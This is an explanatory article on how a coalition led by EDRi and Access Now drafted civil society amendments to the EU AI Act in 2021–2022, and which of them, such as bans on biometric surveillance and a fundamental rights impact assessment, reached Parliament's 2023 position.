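# The EDRi-led civil society amendments to the EU AI Act (2022)

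## How the coalition formed and wrote its amendments, April 2021 to May 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and amended it in 2026. In spring 2022, while Parliament was still settling its position, a coalition of civil society organisations published fifteen issue papers on how the Commission's draft should change. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that then had 45 member organisations, coordinated the work with Access Now, an international group that campaigns on human rights and technology.

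The adopted Act includes versions of some of the coalition's proposals. It is hard to tell whether they are there because the coalition asked for them, since other organisations and many members of Parliament (MEPs) wanted similar things.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. Article 5 would ban a few uses. "High-risk" systems would be allowed if they met a set of requirements. The high-risk category chiefly covered systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, policing and migration control. For chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems, Article 52 (Article 50 in the final Act) would require little more than a notice to the people concerned. The Commission proposed no new requirements for other systems.

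The Commission proposed a short list of bans, each with conditions. It would prohibit AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits their age or disability, but only where physical or psychological harm is likely. It would prohibit social scoring, but only by public authorities or on their behalf. It would also prohibit the police from using live remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces. RBI means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, or other data about their bodies, with a database. This ban had three exceptions, one of which let the police look for suspects in any offence on the European Arrest Warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. EDRi pointed out in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) that the list includes forging administrative documents and trafficking in endangered plants. The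 RBI ban did not cover supermarkets that ran facial recognition on their customers, or police officers who ran the same software on recorded footage.

The 2021 text placed most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or places it on the market. For most uses in Annex III, providers would check their own compliance. The deployer, then called the "user", had to follow the provider's instructions, feed the system relevant data and monitor it (Article 29, now Article 26). EDRi's *Introduce obligations on users of high-risk AI systems* (2022) argues that this was too little. For example, a facial authentication system can pass every technical requirement and still violate people's rights once somebody installs it in a particular shopping centre, which the deployer can foresee but the provider cannot.

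The proposal gave almost no rights to the people affected by AI systems, who had no right to complain and no route to a remedy. It required companies to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, but not to tell job applicants when software had ranked their CVs. Affected people would have to rely on older laws. EDRi's *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems* (2022) lists the gaps in these laws. Data protection law deals with personal data and decisions made solely by machine, while anti-discrimination law covers a limited set of characteristics and leaves the victim to prove what an opaque system did. The Commission did plan a public EU database of high-risk systems (Article 60, now Article 71), but only providers would fill it in, so it would show that a system was on the market but not who was using it or where.

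### The route through Parliament

The AI Act needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Each first worked out its own position. In Parliament, the committees on Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) jointly led work on the Act. IMCO appointed Brando Benifei and LIBE appointed Dragoş Tudorache as rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill.

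The rapporteurs first draft a report with their own amendments. Other MEPs then table theirs, and other committees send in opinions, as the legal affairs committee did in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022). The rapporteurs negotiate compromise amendments with the political groups, which can merge many of the tabled ones. According to IAPP's *European Parliament co-rapporteurs circulate compromise amendments for AI Act* (2022), Benifei and Tudorache were circulating these by the end of September 2022. The lead committees vote on the result and pass it to the plenary, the full Parliament. Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, dates the committees' report to 22 May 2023 and the plenary vote to 14 June. That vote gives Parliament its mandate for the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final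 text.

The best time for an outside group to offer amendments is between the draft report and the tabling deadline, which in this case was a period of six weeks. The rapporteurs released their draft on 20 April 2022, after what Access Now's *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* called "almost a year of delays". Nine organisations responded jointly on 4 May, according to the European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF reacts to European Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Parliament had extended the tabling deadline to 1 June, and members tabled more than 3,300 amendments in the lead committees, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). Each amendment has to give the exact wording and its exact place in a bill of 85 articles, and members' offices are small, so text that an assistant can paste in is useful to them.

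Other groups were also proposing changes to the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sent EU policymakers eighteen recommendations on 31 March 2022 in *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a member of the coalition, says it also published at least three sets of proposals under its own name. An amendment from June 2022 that resembles one of the coalition's may therefore have come from someone else, or from the staff of the MEP who tabled it.

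### Earlier campaigns and EDRi's claims for them

EDRi and Access Now began working on the law before there was a draft. Access Now sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, where it criticised the group's reliance on ethics and argued for regulation based on human rights. EDRi and its partners ran Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance. The campaign included a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must register before organisers can collect signatures.

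EDRi assessed the results of this campaigning in *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*, written in 2021. It claimed that its pressure had put bans on the EU's agenda, that its own phrases appeared in the draft, and that the database of high-risk systems partly answered Access Now's call for a public register. It also reported that 116 MEPs had written in support of its call for red lines. It quoted an unnamed member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet on the influence of civil society ("I would not have imagined this a year ago"), and added that Commission staff had said, some privately, that Article 5 would not exist without the campaigning.

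These are EDRi's own claims, and the evidence for them varies in strength. The Commission's 2021 proposal had a list of bans and its earlier White Paper did not, which is easy to verify, and the timing fits EDRi's account. The phrases EDRi says the Commission borrowed are weaker evidence, because one of them is "persons or groups", which a Commission lawyer could have written without EDRi's influence. The officials who praised EDRi are anonymous, and EDRi itself reported their remarks. EDRi also credited the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and growing support in Parliament, so even by its own account it was not the only influence. It claimed a concrete effect on predictive policing, but the proposal did not ban the practice, and EDRi was asking for that ban in August.

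The August 2021 consultation response contains much of what the coalition proposed the following spring, including an impact assessment before a deployer uses a high-risk system, registration of each system put into use, a full ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) in public spaces, and redress. The groups that EDRi thanked for contributing were mostly digital rights organisations, but the alliance then widened. On 4 October, EDRi and 39 other groups urged MEPs to reject amendments that they said would permit discriminatory predictive policing, Computer Weekly reported. The groups included Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice, and a union of app drivers and couriers.

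### The statement of 30 November 2021

Ten organisations drafted the coalition's common programme, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). At least half were still digital rights groups: EDRi, Access Now, the Panoptykon Foundation (Poland), epicenter.works (Austria), Bits of Freedom (Netherlands), and AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making. The others were Fair Trials, the European Disability Forum (EDF), the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), and ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting.

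AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115 signatories at the launch, though the text of the statement has 114. The number later rose to 123, the figure that AlgorithmWatch and the issue papers give. Amnesty International signed, as did the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, the Future of Life Institute and a good number of small national groups. They agreed on nine recommendations:

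1. Let the EU update the lists of banned and limited-risk systems, and the area headings of Annex III, as technology changes.
2. Widen the existing bans and add new ones, among them emotion recognition, predictive policing and risk profiling in migration control.
3. Give deployers duties of their own, above all a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use a high-risk system.
4. Make deployers register each use in the EU database, and notify the people affected.
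5. Give those people a right to an explanation and to a remedy, and let public interest organisations complain.
6. Require accessibility for persons with disabilities in all AI systems, whatever their risk.
7. Require public figures on the resources AI systems consume and the greenhouse gases they cause.
8. Confine technical standards to technical matters, because industry dominates the bodies that write them.
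9. Close the remaining gaps, such as the exemption for the EU's large migration and security databases in Article 83 (now Article 111), and the thin staffing of enforcement, for which the Commission foresaw between one and 25 posts per country.

### The fifteen papers

The coalition then divided these recommendations into papers on single subjects. Five of them drew on the second recommendation. The paper on military and national security uses has no counterpart in the statement. EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, the web page that collects the papers, names drafters for ten of the fifteen, and Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal* names them for four of the other five.

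| Subject of the paper | Lead or named drafters | Who names them |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the risk categories | Access Now | EDRi |
| Ban on RBI in publicly accessible spaces | EDRi, Access Now | Access Now |
| Ban on predictive policing | Fair Trials, EDRi | EDRi, Access Now |
| Migration and borders | Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Statewatch | EDRi, Access Now |
| Emotion recognition | Access Now, EDRi, EDF | EDRi |
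| Biometric categorisation | Access Now, EDRi | EDRi |
| Duties on deployers and FRIA | EDRi | Access Now |
| Transparency to the public | AlgorithmWatch | EDRi |
| Transparency to affected people | Panoptykon Foundation | EDRi |
| Rights and redress | EDRi | Access Now |
| Accessibility | EDF | EDRi |
| Environmental transparency | AlgorithmWatch | EDRi |
| High-risk uses of biometrics | EDRi, Access Now | Access Now |
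| Military and national security uses | European Center for Not-for-Profit Law | EDRi |
| Technical standards | None named | |

EDRi or Access Now thus helped lead nine papers, and the specialists led most of the rest. Access Now dates publication to May 2022, but the work was spread over several months. The file name of the paper on deployers' duties includes the date 17 February, and that of AlgorithmWatch's paper on the database includes "April".

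Some groups drafted a paper while others only supported it, and the line-up changed from paper to paper. EDRi's *Prohibit all Remote Biometric Identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces* credits seven groups as drafters, including the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and lists AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and two others only as supporters. The six groups that drafted it with EDRi had all contributed to EDRi's consultation response the summer before. Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) lists five drafters and three supporters. One of the supporters, Privacy International, is absent from EDRi's list of collaborating organisations. EDRi's *Prohibit predictive policing and profiling AI systems in law enforcement* (2022) does not separate the two roles, and credits seven names under "drafted by and with the support of". Fair Trials and EDRi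 had led a forerunner to that paper, a joint appeal of March 2022 reproduced in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*.

### Summaries and legal wording

Several of the published papers contain arguments and a summary of the amendments, but not the full text an MEP would have to table. The one on predictive policing has a page and a half of argument followed by what amounts to a call for a ban. The one on redress lists seven amendments in a line or two each. The drafters had evidently written more, since EDRi's *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023) links to Panoptykon's paper under a file name that ends in "without_amendment_text".

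A fuller draft, EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, is public in a document collection at openstate.eu. It covers four of the fifteen subjects: deployers' duties, transparency to the public, transparency to affected people, and redress. In it, the coalition wrote out new Articles 29a, 29b and 55a to 55f in full and proposed changes to Articles 51, 52 and 60. Much of the draft uses Parliament's two-column format, with space for the Commission's text on the left and the amendment on the right.

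The draft is plainly unfinished. The same filler paragraph, about defining affected persons, appears under Articles 51, 52 and 60, and more than a dozen amendments are numbered 5. The draft is probably older than the published papers, because the public version of the paper on deployers' duties quotes a speech by the Dutch digitalisation minister from 30 March 2022, and the draft has the same passage without the quotation. Its wording is therefore good evidence of what the coalition had in mind that spring, but weaker evidence of what any particular MEP received.

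An organisation could support the recommendations without agreeing with all of them. Under the draft's main text, people would be told when an AI system helps to assess their CV or benefits claim. According to a footnote, EDF, a supporter of the recommendations, had wanted such systems prohibited.

### Who paid for the work

At least part of the money came from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools grants from philanthropic foundations. The fund's *Impact report* (2023) covers sixteen organisations that began work in 2021 with grants from its first open call. Six of them were among the ten drafters of the November statement: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon, PICUM and ANEC. All sixteen told the fund that the grants had let them add staff or expertise on AI. Some used a further grant for joint learning to coordinate their advocacy on the AI Act. The report doesn't give sums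 for individual organisations or cover any money for the same work from other donors or the organisations' own reserves.

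## What the amendments asked for

Most of the fifteen papers proposed either banning a use of AI that the Commission would have allowed, or giving deployers more duties and the people affected more rights. The Commission had kept its list of bans short. Slides from 2021 in a Council of the EU working document describe the list as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation". The coalition believed that some uses of AI violate people's rights however well the technology works, and that technical requirements therefore could not make them acceptable.

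### Remote biometric identification

RBI software turns each face in a camera feed into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compares the template with those on a watchlist. Some systems do the same with the way people walk or the shape of their ears. EDRi's paper distinguishes this from verification, which only confirms that somebody is who they claim to be, for example when they unlock a phone with a fingerprint or go through a passport gate. The coalition left verification out of its proposed ban.

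The coalition wanted to replace the Commission's partial ban on police use of remote biometric identification (RBI) with one that had no exceptions, covered both live ("real-time") and recorded ("post") footage, and bound everyone, including supermarkets and town councils. It would apply in any place the public can enter, even for a fee, such as a stadium or a railway station, and in the online equivalents. It would also stop companies from selling systems intended for such use. Two further paragraphs dealt with the databases behind RBI. One was aimed at services like Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The other would hold biometric databases to the data protection rules against collecting too much data and reusing it for new purposes.

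The papers treat "real-time" and "post" RBI alike because both process the faces of people who aren't suspects and may not know about it. EDRi's paper also claims that the extra time in post RBI makes the risks worse, although defenders often present the delay as a safeguard. The paper doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that police with months of stored footage can work out which protests a person attended and whom they met there. However, searching a single recording of an assault for the attacker's face affects far fewer people than a permanent live system does, and the proposed ban wouldn't distinguish between the two.

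The Commission would have made exceptions for a few serious situations. Police could have used live RBI to look for missing children and other victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The amendments that EDRi and its allies opposed in October 2021 were similar. According to Computer Weekly, they would have allowed AI-enabled mass surveillance when "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with a judge's prior approval and strict limits of place and time.

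The coalition answered that a warrant cannot make RBI targeted, because even when a judge authorises a search for one child, the system has to scan everyone who walks past. EDRi's paper cites the Italian data protection authority, which considers this mass surveillance even if the operator quickly deletes the data of people who are not on the watchlist. People might also stay away from a demonstration if they know that a camera may identify them. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022), which 53 organisations sent on 10 May, warned that RBI makes it impossible to be anonymous in public. The EU's data protection authorities had reached much the same conclusion in June 2021, when they called for a ban in public spaces "in any context", as Biometric Update's *Ban biometrics from public spaces, EU data protection authorities recommend* reported.

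These arguments show that every exception harms everyone in the area, but not that the harm is too great to accept when a child is missing. EDRi's paper doesn't estimate how often RBI would help in such a case. The coalition thought governments should never make this trade. It also made the more practical argument that the Commission's conditional ban amounted to a blueprint for mass surveillance. This argument has some merit, since police who may use RBI in an emergency have to install the cameras and software beforehand.

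### Predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Predictive policing systems estimate who will commit a crime or where crime will happen. The Commission classed several of them as high-risk, so police could have used them subject to requirements on data quality and human oversight. The coalition wanted to ban them all, whether the prediction was about a person, a group or a place. In its paper, EDRi points out that a prediction can lead to a search, an arrest or the loss of welfare benefits, and that courts use such predictions in sentencing.

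The paper argues mainly that police records reflect past discrimination, so a system trained on them will send officers back to the people and neighbourhoods they already over-police. The coalition thought this problem was too ingrained for any safeguard to correct. It also argued that these systems undermine the presumption of innocence by treating people as criminals before they have done anything. That objection would hold even for an accurate system, but it fits a score for a named person better than a map of likely burglaries, which doesn't single anyone out. The case against maps therefore relies mostly on the argument about data. The paper makes that argument about every system without examining any, and refers readers to longer studies by Fair Trials and others.

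For most uses of emotion recognition, the Commission's proposal would have required only that the person be notified. The coalition proposed a general ban with a limited exemption for assistive technologies for people with disabilities, according to EDRi's summary. Some of the reasons are in the paper on migration. Scientists doubt that software can read emotions from faces, the systems rely on Western ideas of what honesty looks like, and the facial recognition behind many of them works worst on women with darker skin. The scientific doubts apply equally to an aid for a blind user, so the exemption makes more sense if the objection is partly to coercion. A disabled person can choose to use such an aid, while an asylum seeker can hardly refuse an interview.

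Access Now's *Prohibit remote biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces* (2022) calls for two bans. The first would cover all biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, workplaces (including hiring) and schools. The second would prohibit systems anywhere from inferring sensitive traits such as ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. The paper compares such inference to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face. It names companies that it says were selling related products in the EU, including Spain's Herta Security, which offered gender and racial profiling with its facial recognition. It also quotes the biometrics industry's trade association as saying that nobody can infer sexual orientation or criminal inclinations from a template of a face.

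Both bans needed a new definition. The Commission defined biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, but a system can guess a person's ethnicity from skin colour, or gender from the smell of sweat, without identifying anyone. The provider of such a system could claim that the rules on categorisation did not apply. To close this gap, the coalition proposed adding a definition of "biometrics-based data".

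The first ban is so broad that it would apply even to software that groups shoppers by hair colour. The paper defends this on the ground that hair colour can stand in for race. The second ban makes no exception for researchers who sort faces by skin colour to test whether a system is biased.

### Migration and the EU's databases

The paper on migration makes eight proposals. The first is a recital, or introductory statement, affirming international obligations such as non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to a country where they face torture or other serious harm. The next six would ban more uses of AI or add them to the high-risk list in Annex III.

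| Subject | Ban | High-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessing and profiling individuals | Other risk assessments |
| Lie detectors and similar tools | All uses in migration management | |
| Forecasts of migration | Forecasts used to stop or reduce migration | Other forecasts |
| Biometrics | RBI and categorisation in publicly accessible spaces; discriminatory categorisation anywhere | Other biometric identification, such as fingerprint scans in street checks |
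| Border surveillance | | Systems that detect people, such as drones and sensors |
| Evidence in migration claims | | Tools that assess whether it is genuine |

One of the paper's examples is iBorderCtrl, which Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* describes as a controversial EU-funded project. Before travellers reached the border, an avatar would question them, and software would use their speech and tiny facial movements to estimate the probability that they were lying. Under the Commission's proposal, such a system would be high-risk but legal. Access Now's paper argues that the system would misread people from cultures unlike those in its training data, and that its score would then influence the officer who decides the case. Even Frontex, the EU's border agency, called the performance of a similar American system "dubious" because of the risk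 of bias.

The ban on profiling rests on the claim that these systems judge travellers by characteristics such as nationality rather than by what they have done. Leaving out sensitive data would not help, because education or place of residence can reveal much the same information. The proposal on forecasts is harder to apply because the ban would depend on a forecast's purpose, which an outsider would find difficult to prove. For example, the EU's asylum agency was exploring a tool to predict arrivals, and a government could use the same prediction to prepare beds or to turn people back.

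The paper is also inconsistent about software that the German asylum office uses to check where applicants come from by analysing their dialect. It gives this software as an example of the biometric categorisation that the EU should ban, but a few pages later proposes adding dialect detection to the high-risk list, which would make it legal.

The eighth proposal would end the Article 83 exemption for the EU's large databases. These include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, the system for screening visa-free travellers. ETIAS sorts travellers by predefined risk profiles, a practice the coalition wanted to ban, so a ban that left the exemption in place could miss one of its main targets. The exemption covered only systems put into service up to a year after the Act began to apply, though the paper describes it as if it were total. It also lapsed if new legislation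 significantly changed a system's design or purpose. The coalition still had reason to object, since the databases affect hundreds of millions of people and the EU was exempting its own systems from the Act.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The proposed FRIA shows best how the coalition wanted to regulate systems that it did not want to ban. EDRi's fuller draft sets it out in two new articles, 29a and 29b. Suppose that a city wants to use software to assess claims for benefits, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 29a, it would first have to define the groups of people likely to be affected. Under Article 29b, it would then write an assessment covering:

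- what the system is for, and where and for how long the city will use it;
- whether the use complies with the AI Act and other law, including the law on fundamental rights and accessibility;
- the likely effects on fundamental rights, including indirect ones;
- specific risks to marginalised people, and any increase in inequality;
- effects on the environment, such as energy consumption;
- any other harm to the public interest;
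- how the city will reduce the harms, and how well that is likely to work.

During the assessment, the city would have to notify the relevant national authorities and bodies such as equality agencies, data protection authorities and trade unions, and give them six weeks to respond. If it found a particular risk to one group, such as disabled claimants, it would also have to notify organisations that represent them before it started using the system. It could not use the system if it found no adequate way to reduce the risks. If it went ahead, it would publish the results in the EU database.

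Each new deployment would require a new fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A city that had assessed software for its benefits department, for example, would need another assessment before its housing department used the same software. The city could carry out the FRIA together with the impact assessment that data protection law already requires in some cases.

Besides the risks that only deployers can foresee, EDRi's paper gives a political reason for making deployers do the assessment: if providers alone assess the risks, large technology companies will in effect decide the terms on which public services operate. But Article 29b would let deployers decide whether their own safeguards are adequate, and would not oblige them to follow the advice they receive. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, could use the assessment in an investigation, but nobody would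 have to approve it in advance. Publication would therefore be the main check on a careless or dishonest assessment.

The obvious objection is cost. The draft does not exempt small organisations, so a small company that bought software to rank job applicants would have the same duties and six-week wait as a government ministry. The most detailed reply is in ECNL's *Risk designation and impact assessments*, a separate paper that proposes almost the same assessment for all AI systems, whatever their risk. ECNL points out that many public bodies already have to assess how their systems affect data protection, that standards bodies were working on methods, and that the Dutch interior ministry had developed a human rights assessment for algorithms. It also mentions a trial by Facebook and its partners with ten European AI start-ups.

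This is reasonable evidence that organisations can carry out such assessments, but we can learn little from it about the cost to small deployers, because the Dutch assessment was designed for government, the start-ups were AI companies, and ECNL gives no figures.

### Registration, explanation and redress

The coalition wanted the EU database to show who was using AI and for what. AlgorithmWatch's *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency* (2023), a later version of its 2022 paper, argues that the public needs this information because the Act lets providers and deployers largely assess themselves. Deployers would register each use of a high-risk system before it began, and state its purpose and location, the system's general logic and the results of the fundamental rights impact assessment. If privacy prevented publishing the full results, the deployer would give them to a supervisory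 authority instead.

Public authorities would have to register every use of any AI system, even a low-risk one. AlgorithmWatch justifies this by pointing to the sensitive data authorities hold and the consequences of their decisions. Taken literally, the rule would require a town hall to register its spam filter and estimate its energy use. Some ordinary businesses, including many online shops, would also have to register, because the requirement would cover systems that recommend goods to people based on their behaviour.

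The same businesses would have to tell people that they were using such a system, and so would deployers of high-risk systems. They would state in the notice what the system was for and where to find out more.

People significantly affected by a decision could also ask for an explanation. Under the draft's Article 52, the deployer would have to give the reasons for the system's output, the personal data that mattered most and the category in which the system had placed the person. It would also have to say how far a human was involved and whether people in similar circumstances had received the same result. This right would cover even decisions that a person made with the help of AI, whereas scholars dispute whether data protection law gives a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. Complying would be demanding for deployers, who would have to compare cases and find the reasons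 for outputs that the system may not explain.

The redress chapter, Articles 55a to 55f, would let people enforce these rights. It begins with a general right not to be subject to a system that is prohibited or breaks the Act's rules, and repeats the right to information. Anyone who believed their rights under the Act had been infringed could complain to a national authority, which would have to investigate and report the outcome within three months. They could take the authority to court if it failed to do so, or if they disagreed with its decision. They could also sue the deployer and claim compensation for damage, including non-financial damage.

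Much of this follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in places almost word for word. But the GDPR lets each country decide whether a public interest organisation may complain when no affected person has asked it to, while the coalition wanted to guarantee this right throughout the EU. This matters for AI because people often don't know that a system has assessed them. However, the draft grants compensation only from the deployer, even when the provider's design caused the harm.

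The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended similar rights to make individual complaints and take collective action, as Computer Weekly's *EU Act 'must empower those affected by AI systems to take action'* reported. The institute also recommended bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

### The remaining six papers

Under its own proposal, the Commission could add high-risk uses only within the eight areas already in Annex III. The paper on updating the risk categories proposed letting the EU extend all the lists, including the list of banned practices, as technology changed. This would make the Act more adaptable, but it would also make it somewhat harder for companies to know in advance what is legal.

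The European Disability Forum's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2022) would apply the standards of the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 law on products and services, to every AI system. The Forum argues that the AI Act's risk levels are a poor guide to which systems need to be accessible, because a disabled person can be in danger if they cannot operate a smart home device classified as low-risk.

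AlgorithmWatch's paper on sustainability would require providers of all AI systems to disclose basic information about the systems' environmental impact. The paper on permitted biometrics would add safeguards for uses that remained legal. The paper on national security opposed a blanket exemption. According to Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023), the Commission had exempted only military systems, and the Council added the exemption for national security. The paper on technical standards would limit standards to carrying out decisions that Parliament and the Council had already made, and give civil society and affected groups a larger part in writing the standards.

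## What entered Parliament's position, April 2022 to June 2023

The rapporteurs' draft report of 20 April 2022 met several of the coalition's demands. Benifei and Tudorache proposed banning software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime. They also wanted public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use, deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and individuals to be able to complain to a national authority. But they did not propose changing the Commission's rules on remote biometric identification (RBI) or adding a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

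In its reply of 4 May, Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the coalition compared the draft with the nine recommendations of the November statement. It welcomed a new definition of "biometrics-based data", a term it was also proposing. It complained that the ban on predictive policing would arguably not cover forecasts about places. It also found no right to an explanation, no bans on AI in migration control, and nothing on accessibility or environmental reporting.

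The reply shows what the rapporteurs had offered before the coalition published the whole package. The papers published in May could not have influenced the April draft, although the November statement or early versions of the papers might have.

### The tabled amendments and the compromise talks

MEPs tabled more than 3,300 amendments by June, and in some of his, Tudorache went further than his own draft. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists his amendment 464, which would delete the recital justifying the three exceptions for live RBI. In amendment 450 he added that the use of these systems in publicly accessible places should "therefore be prohibited". In amendment 443 he defended a ban on predictive policing on two of the coalition's grounds, discrimination and the presumption of innocence, but mentioned only predictions about individuals.

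Alviina Alametsä, a Finnish Green MEP, tabled amendments in the transport committee. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, her amendment 156 would delete the exception allowing remote biometric identification for terrorist attacks and other imminent threats. Amendment 132 would replace "user", the term the coalition used, with "deployer", as Parliament later did. Amendment 131 calls the people affected "AI subjects", where the coalition wrote "affected persons". In these amendments, the two MEPs shared some of the coalition's aims but did not copy its wording, and neither proposed adding a fundamental rights impact assessment.

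The FRIA had strong support by summer 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental* reports that Benifei's Socialists and Democrats and several other groups called for one in a committee debate on 30 June 2022. Benifei described it as "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", although he had left it out of his draft ten weeks earlier. The same report describes a broad consensus for banning biometric recognition. Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* reports that by 11 January 2023 the rapporteurs were discussing an assessment that would cover geographical scope, risks to particular groups and environmental impact, all of which are in the coalition's draft.

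### The votes of May and June 2023

The lead committees approved the compromise on 11 May 2023. Before the plenary vote, the centre-right European People's Party tried to reopen the agreement on biometric surveillance. In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi called this an "aggressive last-minute push". The attempt failed, and on 14 June Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Those 499 votes were for the whole text, so they aren't a count of the members who supported the RBI ban.

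The table compares the coalition's main proposals with the April draft and the adopted text. It takes its description of the April draft from the coalition's reply. The European Parliament (2024) later published the adopted text in the Official Journal.

| Proposal | Draft report, April 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live RBI in public spaces | No change | Yes, for use but not for sale |
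| Ban on post RBI in public spaces | No change | In part |
| Ban on predictive policing | Predictions about individuals | Almost in full |
| Ban on emotion recognition | No | In part |
| Ban on biometric categorisation | No | In part |
| Ban on scraping faces for databases | No | Yes |
| Bans specific to migration | No | No |
| FRIA | No | In large part |
| Registration by deployers | Public authorities | In part |
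| Right to an explanation | No | In part |
| Complaints by individuals | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints by organisations on their own initiative | No | No |

### Biometrics and predictive policing

Parliament deleted all three exceptions for live remote biometric identification and the words that limited the ban to the police (amendments 220 to 223), so the ban would also have covered supermarkets and town councils. The coalition had also wanted to stop companies from selling systems intended for such use, but Parliament banned only the use.

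Amendment 227 contains an exception for recorded footage. Police could search it with a judge's authorisation if this was strictly necessary to investigate a specific serious crime that had already happened. The crimes were those in Article 83(1) of the EU's founding treaty, which include terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. This list is much shorter than the Commission's list for live RBI.

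In Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act*, Daniel Leufer of Access Now objected to the exception. He repeated the coalition's claim that retrospective searches are more dangerous than live ones. He also argued that anything short of a full ban was worse than no rule, since police might treat the exception as a legal basis for something that data protection law already forbids. The second objection is partly addressed by Parliament's amendment 228, under which the list of bans would not affect prohibitions in other EU laws, including data protection law. Police could still cite the exception, but they would have to show separately that the search was lawful.

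The ban on predictive policing (amendment 224) is wider than the one in the April draft. It covers groups as well as individuals, administrative offences as well as crimes, and private companies as well as the police. Computer Weekly reported that it also covered predictions about places, but the wording is less clear. The amendment prohibits predictions that rely on profiling a person or on assessing characteristics, "including the person's location", or past criminal behaviour. A map that predicts burglaries using only the times and addresses of earlier ones might fall outside the ban. Parliament also kept some other police profiling and crime analytics on the high-risk list, which would allow them under conditions.

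Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education (amendment 226). A shop could still use it on customers, but the system would be high-risk and the shop would need their consent. Parliament also adopted most of the coalition's second ban on biometric categorisation, which covered sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, with an exception for approved therapy (amendment 217). It did not adopt the broader ban on all categorisation in public spaces, workplaces and schools. Amendment 225 prohibits systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, which is close to what the coalition wanted for services like Clearview AI.

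### Migration

Parliament rejected the coalition's approach to migration more clearly than its approach to policing. It did not ban the profiling of individual travellers or the use of forecasts to stop people from reaching the EU, and proposed classifying both as high-risk instead. Chander and Jakubowska wrote in Social Europe that Parliament had "failed to introduce new provisions" to protect migrants' rights.

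The April 2022 draft added no migration systems to the high-risk list, but the June 2023 text added border surveillance systems that detect or identify people and systems that forecast migration and border crossings (amendments 736 and 737). It also extended the existing entry on asylum and visa applications to tools that assess whether evidence is genuine. Parliament adopted much of what the coalition wanted on the high-risk list, but not the bans that the coalition considered more important.

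The ban on emotion recognition at borders would also help migrants, but it may not cover lie detectors. Amendment 732 keeps "polygraphs and similar tools" on the high-risk list for migration authorities, to the extent that other laws permit them. A provider could argue that its software detects deception and does not infer emotions.

### The impact assessment compared with the coalition's draft

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is the best evidence that the coalition's wording reached the adopted text. The next table compares the articles in EDRi's fuller draft with Parliament's Article 29a (amendment 413).

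| Element | Coalition's draft | Parliament's Article 29a |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "a clear outline of the intended purpose" | Same words |
| Place and duration | "intended geographic and temporal scope" | Same words |
| People affected | "natural persons and groups likely to be affected" | Same words |
| Legality | Fundamental rights, accessibility and the AI Act itself | Fundamental rights |
| Effects on rights | Likely effects, including indirect ones | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects |
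| Marginalised people | Specific risks, and any increase in inequality | Specific risks |
| Environment | Foreseeable effects, including energy use | Foreseeable harmful effects |
| Other harm to the public interest | Yes | No |
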